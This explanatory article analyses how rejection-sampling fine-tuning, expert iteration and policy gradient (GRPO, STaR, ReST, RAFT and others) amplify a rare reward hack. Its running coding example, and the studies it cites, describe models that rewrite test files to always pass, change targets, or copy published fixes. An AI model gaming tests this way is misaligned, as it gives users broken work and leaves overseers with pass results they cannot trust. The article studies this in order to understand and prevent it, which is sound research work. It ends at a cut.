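# Rejection sampling and expert iteration: how much they amplify a rare reward hack

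## Two ways to learn from a sampled success

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration train a language model on its own successful answers. The model writes many answers to each problem, an automatic checker accepts some of them, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the accepted ones as if a person had written them as examples. Developers use these methods mostly where a program can judge success, as in mathematics and coding. The main alternative is policy gradient, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that raise or lower the probability of each sampled answer according to its score.

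Both approaches depend on the checker, which can accept an answer that does not solve the problem. Training then makes that answer more likely. The claim in question is that this effect is stronger in the filtered methods than in policy gradient, because one accepted cheat becomes a complete training example, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

### A task that can be passed in two ways

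*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a simple case of the problem in a small coding environment. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. The file solution.py contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression. A second file, test.py, checks that the expression equals the target and uses each number exactly once.

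Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 20 and the target is 45. The model can fill the slot with (8 − 3) × 5 + 20, which is correct. But it can also write to both files, which gives it other ways to pass the tests. It can replace the check in test.py with a line that always returns True and put anything in the slot, or it can change the target in solution.py to 36 and submit 3 + 5 + 8 + 20.

The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy, in this task the two files as the model leaves them. The *verifier* is the check that determines whether a rollout counts as a success, here a run of test.py. An *honest success* passes and solves the arithmetic problem, while an *exploit*, or reward hack, passes without solving it. Khalifa and colleagues define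 a hack precisely using two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns True without an error, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the problem as originally posed. A hack is a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Their training uses only the proxy reward.

*False positive* is a wider term that covers every wrong rollout the verifier accepts, including one that passes by luck because the tests are incomplete. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, separates ordinary false positives of that kind from reward hacking, where the problem is how the agent got its pass. Passing the tests does not establish that the agent produced the patch by legitimate work.

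This kind of tampering also occurs outside toy problems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists the known ways to hack a test-based reward in real software repositories: changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes agents that find the published fix for a bug and build their patch from it. Such a patch passes the tests but doesn't show that the agent worked out the repair.

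For a given prompt, h is the probability that a rollout is an exploit and s is the probability that it is an honest success. The pass rate is p = h + s. In the example, the verifier accepts only these two kinds of rollout, because an intact test.py rules out lucky passes. The trainer samples N rollouts per prompt.

### The two loops

Policy gradient works in short cycles. The trainer samples N rollouts for each prompt in a batch, runs the verifier on them, weights each rollout by its reward, and changes the model's parameters a little so that well-rewarded rollouts become more probable. Then it discards the rollouts and samples new ones from the updated model. This is called *on-policy* training because the model learns from rollouts sampled from its current version, not an earlier one.

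Filtered fine-tuning does all its sampling before training. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert divides it into four stages: choose prompts, generate N answers to each from the current model, score them, and fine-tune on the best with the same loss used in ordinary instruction tuning. He suggests 10 to 30 answers per prompt or more, since too few make the selection noisy. The trainer can make several passes over the surviving rollouts, called the *kept set*, and usually no step takes into account how probable each example was when the model generated it. A single round of this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and repeating it with a new kept set sampled from the newly trained model is expert iteration. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places the well-known methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in this filtered family.

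| | Policy gradient | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rollouts | the current model | the model as it stood when the round began |
| Rejected rollouts | weight of zero or below | thrown away |
| Accepted rollouts | weight depends on the reward | usually equal weight |
| Steps per batch of rollouts | one, or a few with a correction | as many as several passes need |
| Afterwards | sample again | stop, or begin another round |

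The row on steps per batch simplifies what trainers do in practice. Strict on-policy training needs new rollouts after every step, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, and sampling takes a lot of compute. So trainers often take several steps on one batch. To correct for changes in the model since sampling, they multiply each reward by the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and they clip this ratio when it is too far from 1. Others make only one update per batch, as Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) did in *DeepSeekMath*, where they sampled 64 answers per question.

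Expert iteration comes from game playing. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to imitate the moves that a slow tree search found in the board game Hex, then used the improved network to guide the next search. Their method beat a policy-gradient baseline. AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the idea for Go. For language models, sampling many answers and filtering them replaces the tree search.

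### The term that both updates contain

Written as formulas, the two methods look much more alike than the loops suggest.

Take policy gradient first, in its simplest form, the REINFORCE algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The aim is to raise the expected reward on a prompt, which is the sum over all possible answers of π(y|x) · R(y), where R(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it does not. Only π depends on the model's parameters θ, so the gradient (the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected reward fastest) is the sum of R(y) · ∇π(y|x). Nobody can add that up over all possible answers. But calculus gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, and with that substitution the sum turns into an average over the model's own rollouts:

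∇ (expected reward) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

An average can be estimated by sampling. With N rollouts y₁, y₂ and so on, and a step size η, the REINFORCE update is

θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σᵢ Rᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

Supervised learning starts from a different place. It has a set of example answers and raises the log-probability that the model gives them. If the filter has kept K of the N rollouts, the update is

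θ ← θ + η · (1/K) · Σ (over kept i) ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

Both formulas contain the same gradient, ∇log π(yᵢ|x). For a language model, log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the small pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. A step along this gradient therefore tends to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it. If yᵢ is a rollout that rewrites test.py, the step makes the model more likely to open test.py, delete the check, and continue with the rest of the rewrite.

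Because R is 0 or 1, the rejected rollouts drop out of the REINFORCE sum, leaving the supervised sum divided by N instead of K. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) build their whole analysis on the observation that reinforcement learning for language models mostly looks like supervised learning in which the model generates its own examples. Shao and colleagues make the same point with one general formula, in which each method has its own source of data and its own "gradient coefficient", the number that multiplies ∇log π. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

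Most current policy-gradient training uses something more elaborate than the raw reward. The common choice is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced. It compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt and replaces Rᵢ with an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Implementations generally add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. If N = 8 and the verifier accepts four rollouts, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If three of the accepted rollouts solved the arithmetic and the fourth rewrote test.py, all four still get +1. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model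 learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO therefore makes rejected answers less likely, which filtering does not do. This does not protect against the exploit, because the verifier accepted it and GRPO never penalizes it as a failure.

### Where a difference could come from

The intuitive case against filtered fine-tuning is that it amplifies rare reward hacks. Suppose a model tampers with the tests once in a thousand attempts. When one such attempt passes, it is kept alongside the honest solutions. Fine-tuning doesn't account for how rare the tampering was, so the model is trained on it as heavily as on any other kept rollout, perhaps for several epochs. The next round then samples from a model that tampers more often.

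All of that story is accurate, but most of it also describes policy gradient, so it doesn't show that filtered fine-tuning is *worse*. A sampled exploit gets full reward under policy gradient too. Gui writes that, in general, training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward against its intent, "just as it would reinforce a real solution". *Right in the Right Way* (2026) shows this in the running example. Models trained on Countdown-Code with reinforcement learning, with the test result as their only reward, quickly learned to exploit it, and in sample outputs they abandoned the arithmetic and edited test.py.

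Neither method is more likely to find the exploit. If each rollout has probability h of containing it, the chance that N rollouts include at least one is 1 − (1 − h)^N, however the trainer uses them afterwards. With h = 0.001 and N = 16, that is about 1.6%. Over 10,000 such prompts, the trainer should expect around 160 exploits among 160,000 rollouts. Davis and Recht note that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot start if neither the model nor an engineer can produce a correct answer. Similarly, an exploit that never appears in a rollout cannot be kept for fine-tuning or earn a reward.

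At first, REINFORCE and filtered fine-tuning also mix exploits and honest successes in the same ratio, h to s. The average REINFORCE update is h times the typical gradient of an exploit plus s times the typical gradient of an honest success. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the first step of filtered fine-tuning has exactly this direction but is 1/p times as long. His result is for averages over unlimited data, and a real kept set is noisier. Davis and Recht's calculation shows that, for a single prompt, the average GRPO update also points in this direction.

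If filtered pipelines are more prone to locking in rare exploits, four possible explanations remain once we rule out the fact that they train on whatever passed the filter.

The factor 1/p changes how much weight a success on a hard problem gets relative to a success on an easy one. On a single prompt, a different step size would cancel the factor, but a training run has many prompts with different pass rates and usually one step size for all of them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes this balance, by a different amount.

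The two methods also differ in whether they reuse data. Russo's equivalence covers only the first step. After that, the model has changed but the kept set has not, so further steps pull the model towards the old model's distribution over accepted answers. In practice the trainer has only a limited sample of that distribution, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to it. If the sample contains an exploit, the model trains on it again in every pass, whether or not the current model would still produce it. Policy gradient with fresh sampling can reinforce the exploit again only if the current model produces it again.

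The formulas above assume that the filter keeps every rollout that passes, but many pipelines keep only the highest-scoring rollout, or a limited number per prompt. Such a rule can change the ratio of h to s before training. If tampering with the tests earns a higher score than an honest but imperfect solution, a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring rollout will select the tampering whenever it appears among the samples.

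The last candidate is iteration. When one round of expert iteration raises h, the next round collects more exploits, and this can continue for many rounds. Policy gradient compounds in the same way, with each step acting as a small round, so repetition alone does not favor either method. The two could still differ in how far the model moves between samplings.

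## What each filtered method keeps, discards and repeats

Filtered methods differ in how they draw rollouts, which ones they accept, how many they keep per prompt, and which model they fine-tune. These settings matter a lot for a rare exploit, because one method will almost never draw it, while another can turn a single copy into a sixth of the training data for its problem. Most of the methods date from 2022 to 2024 and their benchmark scores are outdated, but trainers still face the same choices.

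### One greedy attempt, then a hint

The oldest method here is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced it to teach a model step-by-step reasoning from a dataset that has only questions and final answers. Each round goes like this:

1. The model writes one chain of reasoning and an answer for every problem, with about ten worked examples in its prompt.
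2. The trainer keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer.
3. For each failed problem, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If this attempt ends in the right answer, the trainer keeps it but removes the hint, so that the example looks like an unaided solution. The authors call this step *rationalization*.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the result writes the attempts for the next round.

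The first step uses greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token, so it almost never produces a rare exploit. Suppose a model begins the Countdown task by opening test.py with probability 0.001 and by doing arithmetic with probability 0.999. Random sampling produces the tampering about once in a thousand attempts, but greedy decoding starts with arithmetic every time. However, an exploit can also be rare across a dataset because it is the model's most probable answer to only one problem in a thousand. Greedy decoding produces that kind of exploit on its first attempt at the problem.

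Rationalization is much less safe. A model that has seen the answer can reason backwards from it, and the filter checks only that the answer appears at the end. The kept examples can therefore include reasoning that the model would almost never have produced without seeing the answer. Zelikman and colleagues note that these examples also give a stronger training signal than the greedy ones, at least in the first round, because greedy attempts succeed where the model is already confident.

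In their own experiments, the hinted share was small. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model trained on unaided solutions to 78.2% of the training questions and hinted solutions to another 8.5%. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, hinted solutions covered only 0.5%. But *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in preliminary experiments, rationalization substantially increased solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

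Such false positives also occur without hints. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess passes a fifth of the time. Some of the accepted reasoning was circular, of the form "the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this option is the answer."

Instead of using hints, one can sample more attempts at a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models. More of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working gradually became meaningless until the model stopped improving. Several later methods still sample at 0.7 or above because they need many different solutions.

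### STaR as approximate policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to policy gradient. They start from the REINFORCE gradient, in which wrong answers already contribute nothing. STaR differs by decoding greedily instead of sampling, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which reasoning the model explores, and by taking several gradient steps on the same batch.

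For a rare exploit, the first departure is larger. On average, an exploit contributes to a policy-gradient update in proportion to h, but under greedy decoding it contributes either nothing or as much as any other success.

The comparison covers only the loop without hints. The STaR paper suggests treating the hinted attempts as an off-policy estimate, meaning the samples come from a different distribution (here, the model with the answer in its prompt). With the usual probability-ratio correction, reasoning that is a thousand times less likely without the hint would count for a thousandth as much. STaR doesn't apply this correction, so such reasoning enters the training data at full weight.

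### Many samples, then only the distinct ones

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) replaces the single attempt with a large random sample. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They then drew 100 solutions per training question at temperature 0.7 and discarded any with a wrong final answer or a calculation that failed when run in Python. They added the remaining solutions to the human-written ones and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the combined set. They ran this process only once.

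Before training, they also removed duplicates by keeping only one solution with each distinct list of equations. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this reduced the average number of correct solutions per question from 53.3 to 5.25. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct ones, because it had overfitted and kept repeating itself.

Deduplication removes copies of common solutions, which raises the share of rare ones. If one accepted exploit with its own list of equations is added to the 7-billion-parameter model's averages, it makes up 1.8% of the examples before deduplication (one of about 54) and 16% afterwards (one of about six). With the 33-billion model's averages, its share rises from 1.1% to 26%. The increase is larger when the honest solutions are more uniform, because deduplication removes more of them.

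Deduplication has the opposite effect on an exploit that is already common, because it reduces twenty copies of the same tampering to one. How well this works depends on what counts as a copy. Yuan and colleagues treat 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different, because they want the model to learn that order doesn't matter. Under a rule that strict, many superficial variants of the same exploit would remain in the data.

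Trainers have little reason to keep duplicates for the sake of accuracy. A comparison run that kept all the copies performed similarly, but the deduplicated data did better for three of four models and took much less training time.

### Caps and quotas

When each problem gets a fixed number of samples, the filter keeps many solutions to easy problems and few or none to hard ones. Trainers correct this by limiting the easy problems or by sampling the hard ones for longer, and both remedies affect exploits.

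ReST-EM, a method from Singh and colleagues, samples 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on the coding benchmark APPS, both at temperature 0.7. For each problem, it keeps at most ten solutions that reach the correct answer or, for code, pass the tests. It then fine-tunes the base model on them and repeats the process.

If the ten are drawn at random from the accepted solutions, the cap does not change the expected ratio of exploits to honest successes on any one problem, but it does change the mix across problems. The cap can drop an exploit on an easy problem, but it keeps every solution to a hard problem that has ten or fewer accepted solutions. Suppose an easy problem yields 30 honest solutions and a hard one yields three accepted solutions, one of them an exploit. Without a cap, the exploit is one of 33 examples, or 3%. With a cap of ten, it is one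 of 13, or nearly 8%.

Sampling each problem until it has enough correct answers is a much stronger intervention. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset built by rejection sampling, had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems. The paper proposes two remedies. The first samples every problem until it has 40 correct answers. The second sets each problem's quota of correct answers in proportion to its share of failed attempts, with a quota of 192 for the hardest problems. Both cap the number of attempts per problem.

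The sampling temperature was 1.6, just below the level at which the model's output became nonsense. Building the datasets of roughly 590,000 examples each took about 150 million samples in total. In the version with proportional quotas, the hardest category of MATH problems averaged 107 solutions per problem, compared with 8.5 for the easier GSM8K problems. Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 46.6% on MATH with this method, compared with 39.7% after ordinary rejection sampling with a dataset of the same size.

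The effect on exploits follows from simple arithmetic. A fixed sample of N rollouts contains N · h exploits on average, whatever the difficulty of the problem. A quota of k successes takes about k/p rollouts to fill, and k · h/p of the kept examples are exploits. Let h be 0.001 on two problems, with an honest success rate of 0.5 on one and 0.001 on the other:

| | Easy problem (s = 0.5) | Hard problem (s = 0.001) |
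|---|---|---|
| Expected exploits in 32 rollouts | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rollouts needed for 40 successes | about 80 | about 20,000 |
| Expected exploits among those 40 | 0.08 | 20 |

The model's exploit rate per attempt is no higher on the hard problem, but filling the quota takes 250 times as many attempts, and half of the passing samples are exploits. A maximum of 2,048 attempts would reduce the expected numbers of exploits and honest solutions on the hard problem to about two each.

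In DART-Math the filter compares final answers, so the likely failure is a lucky answer after bad reasoning, not tampering with a test. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, but they do not examine the problem further. In a coding environment with writable tests, the same quota rule would be a fairly efficient way to search for exploits.

### Keeping the highest score

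The methods above use a yes-or-no filter. Others use a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to give each output a numerical score, and keep the highest-scoring outputs. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest example. In each round, it samples K answers to each prompt, keeps only the one with the highest reward, and continues fine-tuning the current model on the answers it kept. Because RAFT selects by rank alone, every prompt contributes one example, even if all K answers are poor.

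What this does to an exploit depends on where it ranks. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact distribution that best-of-n sampling produces:

π_best(y) = π(y) · p≤(y)^(N−1) · Σᵢ [p<(y) / p≤(y)]^(i−1), with i running from 1 to N

Here p<(y) is the probability that a random answer scores lower than y, and p≤(y) is the probability that it scores no higher. The middle factor suppresses low-scoring answers, and more strongly as N grows. The sum lies between 1 and N, and is close to N for answers that are rare and good.

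Suppose y is an exploit that has probability h and outscores everything else. Then p≤ is 1 and p< is 1 − h, and the sum is a geometric series equal to [1 − (1 − h)^N] / h. Multiplying by π(y) = h gives 1 − (1 − h)^N, which is the chance of drawing the exploit at least once, because it is selected whenever it is drawn. For small h this is close to N · h, so selection makes the exploit up to N times as common.

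With h = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the exploit makes up about 0.2% of the kept set if the filter keeps every accepted rollout. If the exploit scores highest, its share rises to 1.6% under best-of-16 and 6.2% under best-of-64. If it ties with honest solutions and the trainer picks among them at random, its share stays at 0.2%. If it scores below every honest solution, it can be selected only when the sample contains no honest solution, which almost never happens with these values.

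ReST applies the same pressure in stages. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) tests it on machine translation. In the Grow step, the model writes between 25 and 1,000 translations of each sentence, depending on the dataset, at temperature 0.8. A series of Improve steps then reuses this one collection. Each step fine-tunes the latest model on the translations that score above a threshold, which rises from step to step, for instance through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

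A translation that exploits the reward model to score 0.995 passes all of these thresholds, while most honest translations are filtered out. Suppose 60 honest translations of a sentence pass the first threshold and only one passes the last. The exploit's share grows from one in 61 to one in two, and the model trains on it at every step. Such an exploit is plausible because Gulcehre and colleagues found that this reward model sometimes gave a translation a higher score when they simply repeated the sentence. They also argue that separating sampling from training lets people inspect the kept data for reward hacking before the model trains on it. Dong and colleagues make the same argument for RAFT.

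BOND falls between the two families. It trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution, so that a single sample is as good as the best of n. Sessa and colleagues show that minimizing the forward KL divergence between the two distributions leads to ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, while minimizing the reverse KL leads to a policy gradient whose reward depends on an answer's rank. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, weights the two equally. For each prompt, it draws two answers from a slowly moving average of past models, called the anchor, and one from the current model. It fine-tunes on the better of the anchor's two answers and penalizes the current model's answer if it scores below both.

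Each such step selects between only two candidates, so it can at most double an exploit's frequency, although repeated rounds compound this. In the policy-gradient half, an exploit with a huge score gets the same reward as an answer that merely avoids last place. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that rank-based rewards of this kind are less prone to reward hacking than raw scores. This is plausible, but they did not test it on hacking directly. Google used J-BOND in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 1.1 models.

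### Which model the next round starts from

STaR and ReST-EM go back to the original model before each round of fine-tuning, while RAFT, ReST and J-BOND continue from the latest model. This determines how an exploit can carry over from one round to the next.

Suppose the first kept set contains one exploit, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to cheat. If the trainer continues from that model, the change stays in the weights even if the second kept set contains no exploits. If the trainer restarts from the original model, the exploit survives only if the first-round model produced it again in the second kept set. A restart therefore gives a rare exploit a real chance of disappearing, but it doesn't help once the exploit is common, because the new data will contain many examples of it.

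The researchers who restart did so for a different reason, to prevent overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continued training on code. Performance on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training data. This suggests that continued training accumulates habits specific to the training task. An exploit would be one such habit, although Singh and colleagues did not measure exploits in that experiment.

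The number of passes over the kept set also varies. Zelikman and colleagues began with 40 training steps and increased the number by 20% each round. Tong and colleagues made three passes over their data by default and one for Llama 3 models. Gulcehre and colleagues ran 500,000 steps at every threshold, then picked the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest, which gives an exploit of that reward model another chance to be selected.

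### Where developers still use it

Developers now often combine filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, as in the pipeline described in DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on its R1 model. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It fine-tuned the base model on these and about 200,000 other examples for two epochs, then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. It also fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on the same data.

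In a pipeline like this, the filter selects from the first stage's outputs, so if reinforcement learning has already taught the model an exploit, the kept set will contain many copies of it. Starting again from the base model won't remove those copies. In that case, the policy-gradient stage amplified the exploit, and the filtered stage passes it on.

Distillation raises a different problem, because the student can learn an exploit that it would almost never have produced itself. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection fine-tuning as a method in which a stronger teacher model writes the answers, and calls it widely used for mathematical reasoning. If the teacher's exploit passes the filter, fine-tuning trains the student to copy it, however unlikely the student was to produce it before. Policy gradient on the student's own rollouts could hardly have reinforced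 such an exploit, because it would rarely have appeared in them.

*ReST-RL* (2025) still filters by reward but doesn't train the model to imitate whole solutions. It uses rewards to select promising beginnings of earlier solutions, then has the model write new endings and trains on those with GRPO. An exploit that passes the filter can still influence where the model starts, but it doesn't become a complete example to copy.

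The table compares the main methods, with temperatures where the authors fixed one.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Accepts | Keeps per prompt | Duplicates | Next round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 greedy, then 1 with a hint if it fails | correct answer | 1 | cannot arise | original model |
| RFT | 100 at 0.7 | correct answer and calculations | one per list of equations | removed | no next round |
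| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 at 0.7 | correct answer or passed tests | up to 10 | no rule | original model |
| DART-Math | until the quota is full, at 1.6 | correct answer | 40, or up to 192 | no rule in the quota | no next round |
| RAFT | K | highest score | 1 | cannot arise | latest model |
| ReST | 25 to 1,000 at 0.8 | score above a rising threshold | no limit | no rule | latest model |
| J-BOND | 2 from the anchor, 1 from the current model | better of the anchor's 2 | 1 | cannot arise | latest model |

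## The weight of one rare success in a single update

Once a rare rollout has passed the verifier, its effect on the model depends largely on whether the trainer divides by the number of rollouts sampled, the spread of their rewards, or the number of successes. When many prompts share one step size, this choice determines how much a problem the model passes once in a thousand attempts counts relative to one it passes half the time.

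### Three functions of the pass rate

Let p be a prompt's pass rate and ∇p its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises p fastest. REINFORCE, GRPO and rejection sampling all move the model along ∇p on average, and Davis and Recht show that, for a given number of rollouts, they differ only in the weight w(p) that multiplies ∇p. By the chain rule, w(p)∇p is the gradient of a function of p whose derivative is w, so each method raises its own function of the pass rate.

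The reward in REINFORCE is 1 or 0, so the expected reward is the pass rate. The function is therefore p itself, and the weight is 1.

In a very large group, GRPO subtracts a mean of p and divides by a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own rollouts (probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0). Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update ∇p/√(p(1−p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin√p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same function for GRPO.

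Davis and Recht analyze a version of rejection sampling that samples N answers to a prompt, averages ∇log π over the accepted ones, and skips the prompt if none are accepted. It performs gradient ascent on a function close to log p, whose derivative is 1/p.

| Method | Function it raises | Weight on ∇p | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin√p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2 | 31.6 |
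| Average over successes | log p | 1/p | 2 | 1,000 |

The weights in the last column are for an unlimited number of rollouts, which makes the average over successes look extreme. With a realistic number of rollouts, the gap is much smaller.

GRPO's weight is also symmetric, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.999 gets 31.6 as well. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO, unlike the other two methods, puts extra weight on very easy prompts.

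### Why averaging over successes follows log p

The proof takes a few lines. The pass rate is the total probability of the accepted answers, so

∇log p = ∇p / p = Σ ∇π(y|x) / Σ π(y|x), with both sums over accepted y

Substituting ∇π = π · ∇log π in the numerator gives

∇log p = Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) / Σ π(y|x)

This is a weighted average of ∇log π over the accepted answers, and each answer's weight is π(y|x)/p, its probability given that the verifier accepted something. In other words,

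∇log p = E[ ∇log π(y|x) | y is accepted ]

A trainer who averages ∇log π over accepted rollouts is therefore estimating the gradient of log p.

The right-hand side, which we call g, is the average gradient of a success on this prompt. Since ∇p = p · g, the average REINFORCE update is p · g, which shrinks when successes are rare because failures count as zeros in the average. Filtering ignores how unlikely a success was because it averages over successes alone, and the expected value of that average is g whether the model passes half the time or once in a million attempts.

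Nothing in the proof depends on why the verifier accepted an answer, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same observation about GRPO.

### The weight cannot exceed the number of rollouts

The identity assumes that there is at least one success to average, and for a rare success there usually isn't. Suppose the trainer samples N rollouts and the verifier accepts K of them. If K is at least 1, the accepted rollouts are independent draws from the model's distribution over successes, so their average gradient has the expected value g. If K is 0, the update is zero. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1−p)^N, so the expected update is

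[1 − (1−p)^N] · g = [1 − (1−p)^N] / p · ∇p

The weight on ∇p is therefore [1 − (1−p)^N]/p instead of 1/p. This equals the geometric series 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … + (1−p)^(N−1), which has N terms, none larger than 1, so the weight never exceeds N.

With N = 64, it behaves as follows. The last two columns give the expected push, meaning the number that multiplies g.

| Pass rate p | Success-averaged weight | Success-averaged push | REINFORCE push |
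|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 1/64 | 40.6 | 0.635 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 62.0 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 64.0 | 0.00064 | 0.00001 |

Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the success-averaged push hardly changes, although successes become five times rarer. Between the last two rows, p falls by a factor of 100 and the push falls by a factor of 97. Averaging over successes therefore compensates for rarity only while p is above about 1/N. Below that, the expected push is close to N · p · g, which is proportional to p, as under REINFORCE, but N times as large.

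An exploit that the model produces once in a million attempts is unlikely to appear when a trainer samples 64 rollouts on each of a few thousand prompts, so it is not a serious threat.

A trainer can remove the ceiling by sampling until it has a fixed number of successes. Davis and Recht show that this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p, with the full weight 1/p however small p is. The fixed quotas in DART-Math work this way until a problem reaches its maximum number of attempts, and then a ceiling applies again.

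GRPO's weight also has a ceiling, but a lower one of √(N−1), which is 7.9 for a group of 64. This follows from Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups, which the next example uses.

### One success among 64 rollouts

For N = 64 and p = 0.001, the expected weight on ∇p is about 1 for REINFORCE, 7.8 for GRPO and 62 for the average over successes.

The REINFORCE weight is always 1. For the average over successes, 0.999^64 is 0.93797, and (1 − 0.93797)/0.001 is 62.0.

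For GRPO, the large-group formula gives a weight of 31.6, but a real trainer computes the mean and standard deviation from only 64 rewards, which are usually all zero. Davis and Recht account for this by taking one rollout and counting the successes among the other 63. For each possible count, they subtract the advantage the rollout would get if the verifier rejected it from the advantage it would get if the verifier accepted it. The weight is the average of these differences over all possible counts.

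If no other rollout succeeds, an accepted rollout gets an advantage of √63, or 7.937, and a rejected one gets 0 because all the rewards are then identical. If one other rollout succeeds, the difference between the accepted and rejected advantages is √31 + 1/√63, or 5.694.

| Successes among the other 63 | Probability | Difference in advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9389 | 7.937 | 7.452 |
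| 1 | 0.0592 | 5.694 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 4.689 | 0.009 |

Higher counts add almost nothing, and the sum is 7.8. (This leaves out the small constant in GRPO's denominator. According to Davis and Recht, a larger constant makes GRPO behave more like REINFORCE.)

These are expected values, and no actual update looks like them. In 93.8% of cases, the group contains no success and the prompt contributes nothing under any of the three methods. In 6.0% of cases it contains exactly one. That rollout's gradient then enters the update with these coefficients:

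- REINFORCE multiplies it by 1/64, or 0.016.
- GRPO starts from a mean of 1/64 and a standard deviation of √63/64. The advantage is (63/64)/(√63/64) = √63, and averaging over the group gives √63/64, or 0.124.
- The average over successes has only one term, so the coefficient is 1.

The coefficients match the expected weights. Averaging over successes produces an update of full length g in 6.2% of groups, so the expected update is 0.062 · g, or 62 · p · g. With REINFORCE, a group contains 0.064 successes on average, each with a coefficient of 1/64, so the expected update is 0.001 · g, or p · g.

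On a single prompt, a smaller step size could cancel these differences, so the useful comparison is between two prompts that share one. Here the easy prompt has p = 0.5 and the hard one p = 0.001, with 64 rollouts each:

| Method | Expected push, easy prompt | Expected push, hard prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.50 | 0.001 | 500 |
| GRPO | 0.99 | 0.0078 | 127 |
| Average over successes | 1.00 | 0.062 | 16 |

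This is probably the fairest measure of the difference. The hard prompt has less influence than the easy one under every method, but averaging over successes shrinks the gap from 500 to 16. Compared with GRPO, which most trainers would use instead, the change is a factor of eight.

When the hard prompt produces its one success, success-averaging gives that rollout as much influence as the easy prompt's roughly 32 successes combined. If the rollout is an exploit, all of that influence goes to reinforcing the exploit.

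### Pooling all successes removes the extra weight

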